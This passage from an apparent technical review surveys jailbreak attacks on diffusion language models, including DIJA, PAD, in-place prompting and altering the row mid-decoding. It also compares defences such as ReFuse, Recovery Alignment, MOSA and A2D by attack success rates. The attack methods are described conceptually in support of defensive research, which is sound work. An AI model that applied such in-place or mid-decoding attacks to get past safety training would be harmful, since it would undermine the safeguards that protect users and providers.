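| Dream-7B | 35.8% → 36.0% | 46.5% → 44.5% | 42.5% → 41.0% |

The method prevents roughly a quarter of the successful attacks on LLaDA-8B-Instruct but has almost no effect on Dream. Dream's low starting figures are also misleading, because they average the results of two judges that differed widely. On JailbreakBench, Llama Guard 4 counted 64.3% of the undefended responses as unsafe and gpt-oss counted 7.3%, which gives an average of 35.8%.

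The method worked much better against an older attack that places a long set of instructions before the request. On JailbreakBench, it cut that attack's success rate on LLaDA-8B-Instruct from 32.7% to 0.7%. The developers did not test the method against PAD or any adaptive attack.

An ablation on LLaDA-8B-Instruct suggests that the remasking matters more than the steering. DIJA succeeded in 85.5% of cases with no defence and 63.4% with every component in place. Removing the detector, which triggers the remasking, raised the success rate from 63.4% to 84.0%, while removing the steering raised it to 73.5%. When the method remasked the first block but left the prompt alone, DIJA still succeeded in 82.0% of cases.

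Steering may be weak partly because its gate averages over every token already in the response. Under DIJA, those tokens are at first only the attacker's harmless-looking phrases, so the gate could stay nearly closed during the steps that matter most.

The developers also varied how much of the prompt the method erased. Raising the share from 60% to 100% cut DIJA's success rate from 77.9% to 26.5% and increased refusals on XSTest from 13.2% to 17.0%. They infer that harmless requests survive partial erasure better than attacks do. A simpler explanation is that the detector rarely flags harmless requests, so the method rarely erases them.

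The defence's drawbacks seem modest. It adds 19.5% to the computation when the detector runs once and 39.4% when it runs after every block. Running it after every block lowered DIJA's success rate a little further, from 59.3% to 52.6% as measured by Llama Guard 4. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.5% to 73.0%, and its refusal rate on XSTest rose from 11.5% to 13.8%.

### Steering away from unsafe examples

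The Safety-Aware Denoiser (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) changes the model's word probabilities directly. The provider supplies about 500 to 1,000 examples of text the model should not produce, and the method uses them to estimate what the model would predict if its training data had contained nothing like them.

Suppose that, given the current state of the response, there is a probability $\pi$ that the finished text will be unsafe. The model's ordinary prediction $p$ is then a mixture, $p=(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{safe}}+\pi\,p_{\text{unsafe}}$. Solving for the safe part gives

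$$p_{\text{safe}}=p+\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\big(p-p_{\text{unsafe}}\big).$$

If the garden centre treated recipes as unsafe, the model might give "flour" a probability of 0.30 at a position where its probability in recipes is 0.90. With $\pi$ at 0.2, the corrected probability is $0.30+0.25\times(0.30-0.90)=0.15$.

The formula is exact, but nobody can calculate $\pi$ exactly, because that would require comparing the response with all the safe training data at every step. The method instead uses an estimate based on how closely the response matches the unsafe examples, multiplied by a constant that the researchers choose. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues point out in their later paper that the theoretical guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the working version.

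On WildJailbreak's requests, the method lowered PAD's success rate from 45.6% to 29.6% on LLaDA-8B-Instruct and from 43.6% to 29.0% on LLaDA-1.5. DIJA's rate on the same models fell only from 59.5% to 57.4% and from 64.3% to 62.8%. These are the best results from several settings, so they may slightly overstate the method's effect. The correction changes probabilities only at masked positions, so the attacker's text stays in place. PAD's general connectors allow many harmless continuations that the correction can make more likely, but DIJA's more specific phrases allow few.

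The method cut LLaDA's refusal rate on direct harmful requests from 87.4% to 6.6%, yet the attack success rate stayed at about 4%. So most responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers. They may have been harmless alternatives or just poor text, and the difference would matter a great deal to users.

An extension called SADDER, from October 2026, applies the correction only at positions where the model's hidden state is closer to the average for harmful responses than to the average for safe ones. On Dream, Yusuf and colleagues found that a version using the full correction in the first steps lowered PAD's success rate from 51.7% to 42.7% and DIJA's from 82.0% to 78.7%. Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions dropped from 55.5% to 17.9%, but Dream gave harmful answers to 6.9% of the unsafe questions that XSTest pairs with them, up from zero.

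### Detecting the attack before decoding

The strongest published results come from ReFuse, which Hazimeh and colleagues introduced in November 2026. It leaves the decoding procedure alone and decides whether to refuse before the first token. Two simple classifiers examine the model's hidden states. One uses the states at the positions of the prompt, and the other uses the states at the masked positions of the response. Each produces a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful the request seems, and ReFuse combines them:

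$$s=\lambda\,p_{\text{prompt}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{response}}.$$

If $s$ reaches a threshold, the server returns a standard refusal. The researchers trained the classifiers on 1,024 harmful and 1,024 harmless requests, all without jailbreaks, so the training data included neither PAD nor DIJA attacks.

| Model and attack | No defence | Prompt classifier | Response classifier | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
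| LLaDA-8B-Instruct, DIJA | 97.14% | 63.43% | 6.29% | 8.57% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct, PAD | 67.22% | 1.67% | 12.78% | 1.11% |
| Dream-7B, DIJA | 94.29% | 79.43% | 44.00% | 22.86% |
| Dream-7B, PAD | 39.44% | 4.44% | 37.78% | 2.78% |

The response classifier succeeds against DIJA on LLaDA, although Bach and colleagues found that the model's word predictions no longer lean towards refusal under DIJA, even in the first pass. The model's hidden states apparently still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. DIJA seems to leave this information in place but stop the model from acting on it.

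ReFuse adds only one pass through the model to dozens of denoising steps. The average refusal rate on harmless science, maths and coding tasks stayed below 1% on LLaDA, and refusals on XSTest rose from 12.2% to 15.6%. Its main weakness is on Dream, where ReNeLLM, an older attack that hides the request in a larger piece of text, still succeeded in 87.2% of cases.

Hazimeh and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which PAIR rewrote each request using the detector's score as feedback. After nine rounds, PAIR had succeeded on 11.11% of the harmful requests. That is far better than DiffuGuard's result under repeated rewriting, but the two tests are not comparable because PAIR changes only the prompt, while the attack on DiffuGuard also had fixed text in the response. An attacker with a copy of the model could use gradients to lower both scores at once, but the researchers leave this attack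 to future work.

ReFuse might cause fewer false alarms on forms than DiffuGuard, since its classifiers detect signs of harm rather than any large change in the model's state. But their training data consisted of ordinary requests followed by a row of masks, and the tests on harmless tasks also used ordinary requests. Forms, such as a restaurant's booking form, would be new to the detector, so it could flag harmless ones or miss harmful ones.

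## Can safety training remove the weakness?

More refusal training of the usual kind hardly helps. Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream on harmful requests paired with refusals. The DIJA attack still succeeded in 79.6% to 85.4% of cases on HarmBench, compared with 82.7% to 84.4% before. Such training mainly helps when the response region starts empty, which it never does with in-place prompting.

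Bach and colleagues showed that the models can already distinguish direct harmful requests from harmless ones in the first pass. However, the models lack training in acting on this distinction when the row already contains other text. Four groups have proposed training methods that might help. The methods differ mainly in which rows the model is trained on.

### Training on the attack itself

Wen and colleagues call their method refusal-aware denoising alignment. They took about 10,000 harmful instructions from two public datasets, turned each into a DIJA prompt, and paired it with a standard refusal. With $s$ for the DIJA prompt, $r$ for the refusal and $\tilde r$ for its partly masked copy, the training minimises

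$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i:\,\tilde r_i=\mathrm{M}}\log p_\theta(r_i\mid s,\tilde r)\right].$$

Apart from a weighting factor, this is the ordinary fine-tuning objective with a DIJA prompt in place of a plain request. For the garden centre's assistant, one training example would be the question about bread and the skeleton beginning "For the dough, combine □ □ □", with "Sorry, I can only help with gardening" as the correct response.

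The table shows how DIJA did against LLaDA-8B-Instruct before and after this training.

| Benchmark | Responses without a refusal phrase | Evaluator's result |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 96.3% → 33.8% | 55.5% → 32.5% judged harmful |
| JailbreakBench | 95% → 19% | 81% → 25% judged harmful |
| StrongREJECT | 92.7% → 30.9% | score of 60.8 → 29.4 |

On JailbreakBench, the evaluator judged 25 of the 100 responses harmful, but only 19 of the 100 lacked a refusal phrase. At least six of the responses judged harmful therefore also contained a refusal phrase. Some of these phrases may have been legal warnings.

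Where the researchers placed the refusals could also explain the mixture. Wen and colleagues say in one passage that the refusal replaces the harmful content in the gaps, and in another that it is appended to the whole prompt. If they appended it, the model learned to apologise after the skeleton but not what to put in the gaps, so it could still fill in the recipe and add an apology at the end.

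The test requests were new, but the attack was the one used in training. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the training protects against PAD, forced openings or a version of DIJA redesigned to look different. Wen and colleagues want the model to recognise the structure of the attack, which could lead it to refuse harmless requests from ordinary users. Every training example was harmful, so text alternating with masks was always followed by a refusal. A model could fit this data perfectly by refusing every form, including the restaurant's booking record.

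Accuracy fell on five of seven general benchmarks. The largest drop was on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 32.4% to 27.5%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. BBH, a set of reasoning problems, fell from 51.5% to 47.8%, while GSM8K and MMLU-Pro rose slightly. Wen and colleagues point out that they didn't mix in any of the model's earlier training data, which would probably have reduced the drop in accuracy. Adding harmless forms could also have helped the model learn to tell them apart from attacks.

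### Learning to recover

Yamabe and Sakuma train on rows that contain pieces of a harmful answer, following from their finding that even one such token can divert a model. Their method, Recovery Alignment, repeats these steps:

1. Take a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $h$ from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.
2. Choose a denoising step $t$, keep about as many tokens of $h$ as the model would have committed by then, and mask the rest.
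3. Let the model complete the response from this row.
4. Score the finished response with a reward model, a separate model that rates safety and usefulness.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

With $m_t$ for the masking in the second step, $T$ for the last denoising step and $R$ for the score, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,h)}\big[R(x,y^{(T)})\big],\qquad y^{(t)}\sim m_t(\cdot\mid h),\quad y^{(T)}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^{(t)}).$$

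The model generates different continuations and learns from their scores, with no correct response in the data to copy. The researchers therefore don't have to write thousands of safe responses that fit around fragments of harmful ones, which Yamabe and Sakuma say would be expensive.

The training starts with easy rows and gradually makes them harder. At training step $s$ out of $S$, the method sets

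$$t=\left\lfloor t_{\min}+\frac{s}{S}\,(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\right\rfloor.$$

If $t$ rose steadily from 0 to 32 over training and the model committed one token per step, it would practise with about 16 harmful tokens halfway through. Choosing $t$ at random worked less well than raising it gradually, and keeping it at its maximum worked poorly. The model never saw the hard cases when the maximum was low, but it rarely produced a safe response to learn from when the maximum was high. When the researchers raised the maximum too far, the model learned to write meaningless text that the reward model scored well.

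Yamabe and Sakuma also ran the same training from empty rows, which lets us isolate the effect of the starting row. The figures below are attack success rates on LLaDA-8B-Instruct for JailbreakBench's requests, judged by GPT-4o.

| Attack | Original model | Same training, empty rows | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 tokens of a harmful answer | 44.0% | 22.0% | 1.3% |
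| 16 tokens of a harmful answer | 88.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| 32 tokens of a harmful answer | 96.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |
| PAD | 67.3% | 40.7% | 1.0% |
| DIJA | 92.0% | 82.3% | 35.7% |
| PAIR | 44.3% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| Crescendo | 81.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7% | 75.7% | 72.3% |

The large gap between the last two columns for PAD and DIJA is the best evidence that ordinary safety training fails because it always starts from a row of masks. Neither attack appeared in the training data, so the model didn't just learn the form of one attack.

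PAIR, Crescendo and ReNeLLM change only the prompt. Crescendo works up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Yamabe and Sakuma think recovery training helps against prompt-only attacks because any successful attack has to put harmful tokens into the row at some point, which gives the model another chance to detect them. This would explain the results for PAIR and Crescendo. Against ReNeLLM, which disguises the request, training from contaminated rows gave almost no benefit over training from empty ones, presumably because the model has to detect that something has gone wrong before it can recover.

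DIJA's remaining success rate depends largely on the judge. GPT-4o classified 35.7% of responses as harmful, but Llama Guard 3 classified only 11.7% as harmful, and only 19.3% lacked a refusal phrase. At least 16% of responses therefore contained a refusal phrase but were still classified as harmful by GPT-4o. The model may have refused in some gaps and complied in others. It probably recovered from PAD much more often because PAD's connectors leave gaps long enough for a complete refusal.

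Recovery Alignment was less effective on MMaDA-8B-MixCoT, where PAD's success rate fell from 99.3% to 24.3% and DIJA's from 97.3% to 70.0%. The original model complied with 79.7% of direct requests, so it had to learn to refuse and to recover at the same time.

Safety training barely changed LLaDA's average score over eleven benchmarks, which went from 52.2% to 52.6%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model solved eight fewer, and its score fell from 22.0% to 17.1%. Accuracy on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, fell from 74.4% to 71.6%, while TruthfulQA rose from 47.6% to 53.4%. None of the eleven benchmarks measures how well the model still completes a harmless form.

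### Training the middle of the response

Xie and colleagues base their method on an asymmetry they see between attackers and defenders. In an autoregressive model, both sides compete to control the opening words. In a diffusion language model, developers can train any position directly, while an attacker who can only write prompts can influence the opening but has very little control over what appears 30 tokens later. On this reasoning, developers should put the refusal in those later positions.

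Their method, MOSA (short for "middle-token safety alignment"), trains the model to predict a refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. For each harmful request, it takes one refusal sentence $a$ and one harmful continuation $b$ from prepared lists. It slides each sentence along the window and records the best fit:

$$F(a)=\max_{k}\sum_{j=1}^{|a|}\log p_\theta(y_{k+j-1}=a_j\mid x).$$

The reward is $F(a)-F(b)$, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's predictions. Each refusal sentence ends with an end-of-text token. If an attacker gets the garden centre's assistant to begin a recipe, the assistant should break off after a few dozen words with something like "therefore I can't answer this question".

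The training used 3,000 harmful questions and took about 12 minutes on two GPUs. To test the choice of position, Xie and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but rewarded refusals at the start of the response. They then ran eight prompt-only attacks on both models and the original LLaDA, using their own judge and requests from AdvBench. The average success rate was 73.3% on the original, 29.6% on the model trained to refuse at the start of the response, and 6.8% on the model trained to refuse in the middle.

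Some of these defended responses were incoherent rather than clear refusals, because the model began to comply and then switched to a refusal partway through. The method was weakest against two attacks that disguise the request, one of which succeeded in 14.3% of cases. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 68.3% on GSM8K, from 66.4% to 65.9% on MMLU and from 32.8% to 30.4% on HumanEval.

Xie and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, changing three of the eight to target the middle of the response instead of the opening. Using their own judge, they measured success rates of only 3.8% to 5.1%. But these attacks still had to work through the prompt. In-place prompting removes the asymmetry, because an attacker who can write into the response region can reach the 40th token as easily as the first.

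Yamabe and Sakuma tested MOSA against such attacks on LLaDA-8B-Instruct. It cut PAD's success rate from 67.3% to 32.3%, but DIJA's only from 92.0% to 86.7%. They attribute this to MOSA also starting its training from a row of masks. Against PAD, MOSA did little better than a standard form of preference training, which cut the rate to 35.3%.

### Position and time are different things

Xie and colleagues conclude that tokens in the middle of the text matter most for safety, while Li and colleagues conclude that tokens decoded in the early steps do. These conclusions don't necessarily conflict, because a token's position in the text is different from the step at which it is decoded.

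A token's position is its place in the row, and its time is the step at which it becomes fixed. In LLaDA's ordinary decoding, the two roughly match. If LLaDA fills 128 positions in 32 steps, it usually fixes the 60th token around step 15. With in-place prompting, the two no longer match. If a user writes "bake it at" at position 80, those words come late in the text but are fixed before the first step.

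The experiments behind the two claims varied different things:

| Experiment | Position of the inserted text | Time of insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, forcing "Sorry" | always the first position | from step 1 to step 32 |
| Xie and colleagues, fixing a phrase | from the first token to the 160th | always before step 1 |
| Yamabe and Sakuma, inserting part of a harmful answer | random | from step 1 to step 32 |

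Li and colleagues found that missing an attack is worse for the defender at earlier denoising steps, while Xie and colleagues found that middle positions in the text are more sensitive. These findings can both be right, and Singh also describes them as complementary. The evidence for Li and colleagues' claim about timing is stronger, however, because the phrases in Xie and colleagues' test differed in wording as well as position.

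One possible reason that training the middle worked so much better than training the start is that LLaDA already refuses at the start. More training there strengthens a barrier that the attacks were designed to get past, whereas a refusal in the middle adds a second one. The end-of-text token also limits how much the model can write after a compliant opening.

Training the middle of the text may also change the early denoising steps. The model predicts every position in its first pass, so a higher probability of refusal at positions 20 to 60 gives decoding more places where it could commit a refusal in the first few steps. MOSA could therefore succeed because early steps matter most, even if the middle of the text is not especially important.

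### Refusing at any position and any step

Jeung and colleagues try to cover both position and time. Their method, A2D (short for "Any-Order, Any-Step Defense"), trains the model to put an end-of-text token in every gap of a harmful response. They take a harmful answer, draw a masking rate at random between 0 and 1, and mask each token with that probability, as in LLaDA's original training. With $y^\star$ for the token that the model should predict, the objective is to minimise

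$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i:\,\tilde y_i=\mathrm{M}}\log p_\theta(y_i^\star\mid x,\tilde y)\right],\qquad y_i^\star=\begin{cases}\text{end-of-text} & \text{if } y \text{ is harmful},\\ y_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the garden centre treated recipes as harmful, it would train the model to fill all three gaps in "For the dough, combine □ □ and □" with end-of-text tokens. Because the masking rate varies, the training recipes would range from those with only one word visible to those with only one word missing.

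The 30,000 training examples, from BeaverTails, also include safe answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones. For both, the model has to restore the original words. The correct predictions for a harmful request therefore depend on the visible text of the response. After the question about bread, the model should fill the gaps in a partly masked recipe with end-of-text tokens, but fill those in a partly masked refusal with the rest of the refusal.

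End-of-text tokens suit this role because the model already uses them as padding. Jeung and colleagues also tried a symbol the model had never seen, a common word such as "the", and a rarer word. All three stopped nearly every DIJA attack, but the model's MMLU accuracy was 55.3% to 60.5%, compared with 63.2% with end-of-text tokens.

A2D reduced the success of every attack in the main comparison:

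| Attack, on HarmBench | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIJA | 82.9% → 1.3% | 82.7% → 3.5% | 84.4% → 0.0% |
| Forced opening | 69.6% → 1.9% | 67.7% → 3.8% | 64.0% → 0.0% |
| PAIR | 77.5% → 12.3% | 70.6% → 11.3% | 11.0% → 3.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5% → 16.7% | 58.3% → 22.1% | 41.5% → 9.4% |

DIJA's success rate stayed below 4% in all five filling orders tested, including right to left. In a harder test, the attacker supplies a nearly complete harmful answer with one sentence missing. The success rate on this test was close to zero on all three models, whereas every other training method in the comparison left it above 60% on Dream.

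When Jeung and colleagues repeated their token-by-token comparison with the base model, the difference in predictions no longer faded after the first steps but stayed large as more of the harmful answer became visible. They did not test PAD, but it would probably also do badly, because A2D resisted DIJA and forced openings.

### What A2D costs

The effect on ability was small and varied between models. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the average for general knowledge and reasoning went from 66.6% to 66.2%, mathematics and science from 41.4% to 40.6%, and coding from 32.6% to 35.0%. The largest drop was in mathematics and science on LLaDA-1.5, from 46.9% to 44.8%.

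Jeung and colleagues found that models trained with A2D refused none of XSTest's harmless questions. They also tested 70 long, harmless prompts that sound harmful. On every model, A2D gave higher compliance than the other kinds of safety training, but not always higher than the original model. LLaDA-8B-Instruct complied with 55.7% of these prompts before A2D training and 47.1% after, a difference of six prompts. On LLaDA-1.5, compliance rose from 45.7% to 54.3%, so there is no consistent sign of overcaution.

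A less obvious drawback is that the model refuses without saying so. If the customer uses the DIJA skeleton for bread, the finished response could read "For the dough, combine. Let it rise for, then bake it at until." This withholds the details, but a user with an innocent request could easily mistake it for a fault. The provider would need to recognise such responses and replace them with an explanation.

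A high probability of end-of-text tokens at the leftmost masked position in the first pass acts as a warning signal, so the server can stop at once. With a threshold of 0.9, this made refusals of AdvBench's requests six times as fast, but the server wrongly stopped 1.6% of XSTest's harmless questions. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times as fast but stopped more harmless questions. The ReFuse detector from Hazimeh and colleagues allows a similar early decision without retraining the model.

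### Recognising a form or escaping a bad state

The four methods train the model in very different ways. All the DIJA figures below are for LLaDA-8B-Instruct on JailbreakBench, but each group used its own judge and settings, and the MOSA figures come from Yamabe and Sakuma's test.

| Method | Rows used in training | What the model learns to write | DIJA's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-aware denoising alignment | DIJA prompts | a standard refusal | 81% → 25% |
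| MOSA | rows of masks | a refusal in the middle | 92.0% → 86.7% |
| Recovery Alignment | fragments of harmful answers | whatever the reward model prefers | 92.0% → 35.7% |
| A2D | harmful answers with any share masked | end-of-text tokens in every gap | 87.5% → 1.3% |

Refusal-aware denoising alignment teaches the model to recognise an attack's form. Its result against DIJA looks better than Recovery Alignment's, but of the two methods, only it trained the model on DIJA. MOSA adds a second refusal to responses that start normally. The model never practises with an attacker's text in the sequence, so it doesn't learn to recognise an attack's form or to recover from an attack.

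Recovery Alignment and A2D both train the model to deal with a bad state, regardless of which attack produced it. Their training data consists of ordinary harmful answers with random gaps, while DIJA's fixed text looks harmless and follows a deliberate pattern. Both methods still work against DIJA, which is good evidence that they teach the model something more general than the form of a particular attack.

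A2D probably does better because it trains the model to refuse with end-of-text tokens, which fit in a gap of any length. A model trained with Recovery Alignment has to find safe words that fit around the attacker's text, and few sensible refusals fit between "bake it at" and "until". In-place prompting exploits this conflict between refusing and writing coherent text, and end-of-text tokens remove it. Path dependency also starts to help the defender, since each end-of-text token the model commits makes the next one more likely.

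A2D is also better suited to a service that offers form-filling. Its training data includes harmless answers with random words missing, and filling these in is much like filling in a form, so the model should learn that gaps are acceptable when the surrounding text is safe. This would still need testing on real forms, because a booking record has a stricter layout than a paragraph with missing words.

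### Attacks on the trained models

Singh trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct with A2D's published code and tested it against an attacker who can alter the row partway through decoding. The attack succeeded on 89.9% of HarmBench requests against the trained model and 76.1% against the original. Singh attributes the higher rate to A2D's silent refusals leaving no words in the row to counteract the change. Singh also proposes a detector that compares the row with the model's earlier predictions. In a small test on the original model, it caught all 50 attacks with no false alarms.

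An attacker needs control of the decoding procedure to do this, so the result matters most for open models. A2D's results against DIJA are more relevant to a hosted service that lets users write only into the starting row.

Even there, "any bad state" means any state like those in the training data. Recovery Alignment and A2D choose at random which words of a harmful answer stay visible, but an attacker can search for the words that work best. *Adversarial training* is a standard response to this problem: the developers search for the worst case themselves and train on it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to autoregressive models. For each request, the method builds a set $A$ of partly harmful outputs, picks the one that most favours a harmful continuation, and trains the model to refuse from there:

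$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,z^\star)\big],\qquad z^\star=\arg\max_{z\in A}\Phi_\theta(z).$$

Here $r$ is the refusal, and $\Phi_\theta(z)$ measures how strongly the partial output $z$ favours harmful continuation over refusal.

For the garden centre, this would mean finding the words that make its assistant most likely to continue with a recipe, instead of leaving random words from a recipe in place. Developers could combine such a search with A2D or Recovery Alignment, but the search would be much harder in a diffusion language model than in an autoregressive one. An attacker who fixes four tokens at the start of an autoregressive model's answer has only one set of positions to use. In a response region of 128 positions, there are about 10.7 million ways to place four tokens, before considering which tokens to use. Developers could check only a small sample of these,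 and an attacker would need to find just one they missed.
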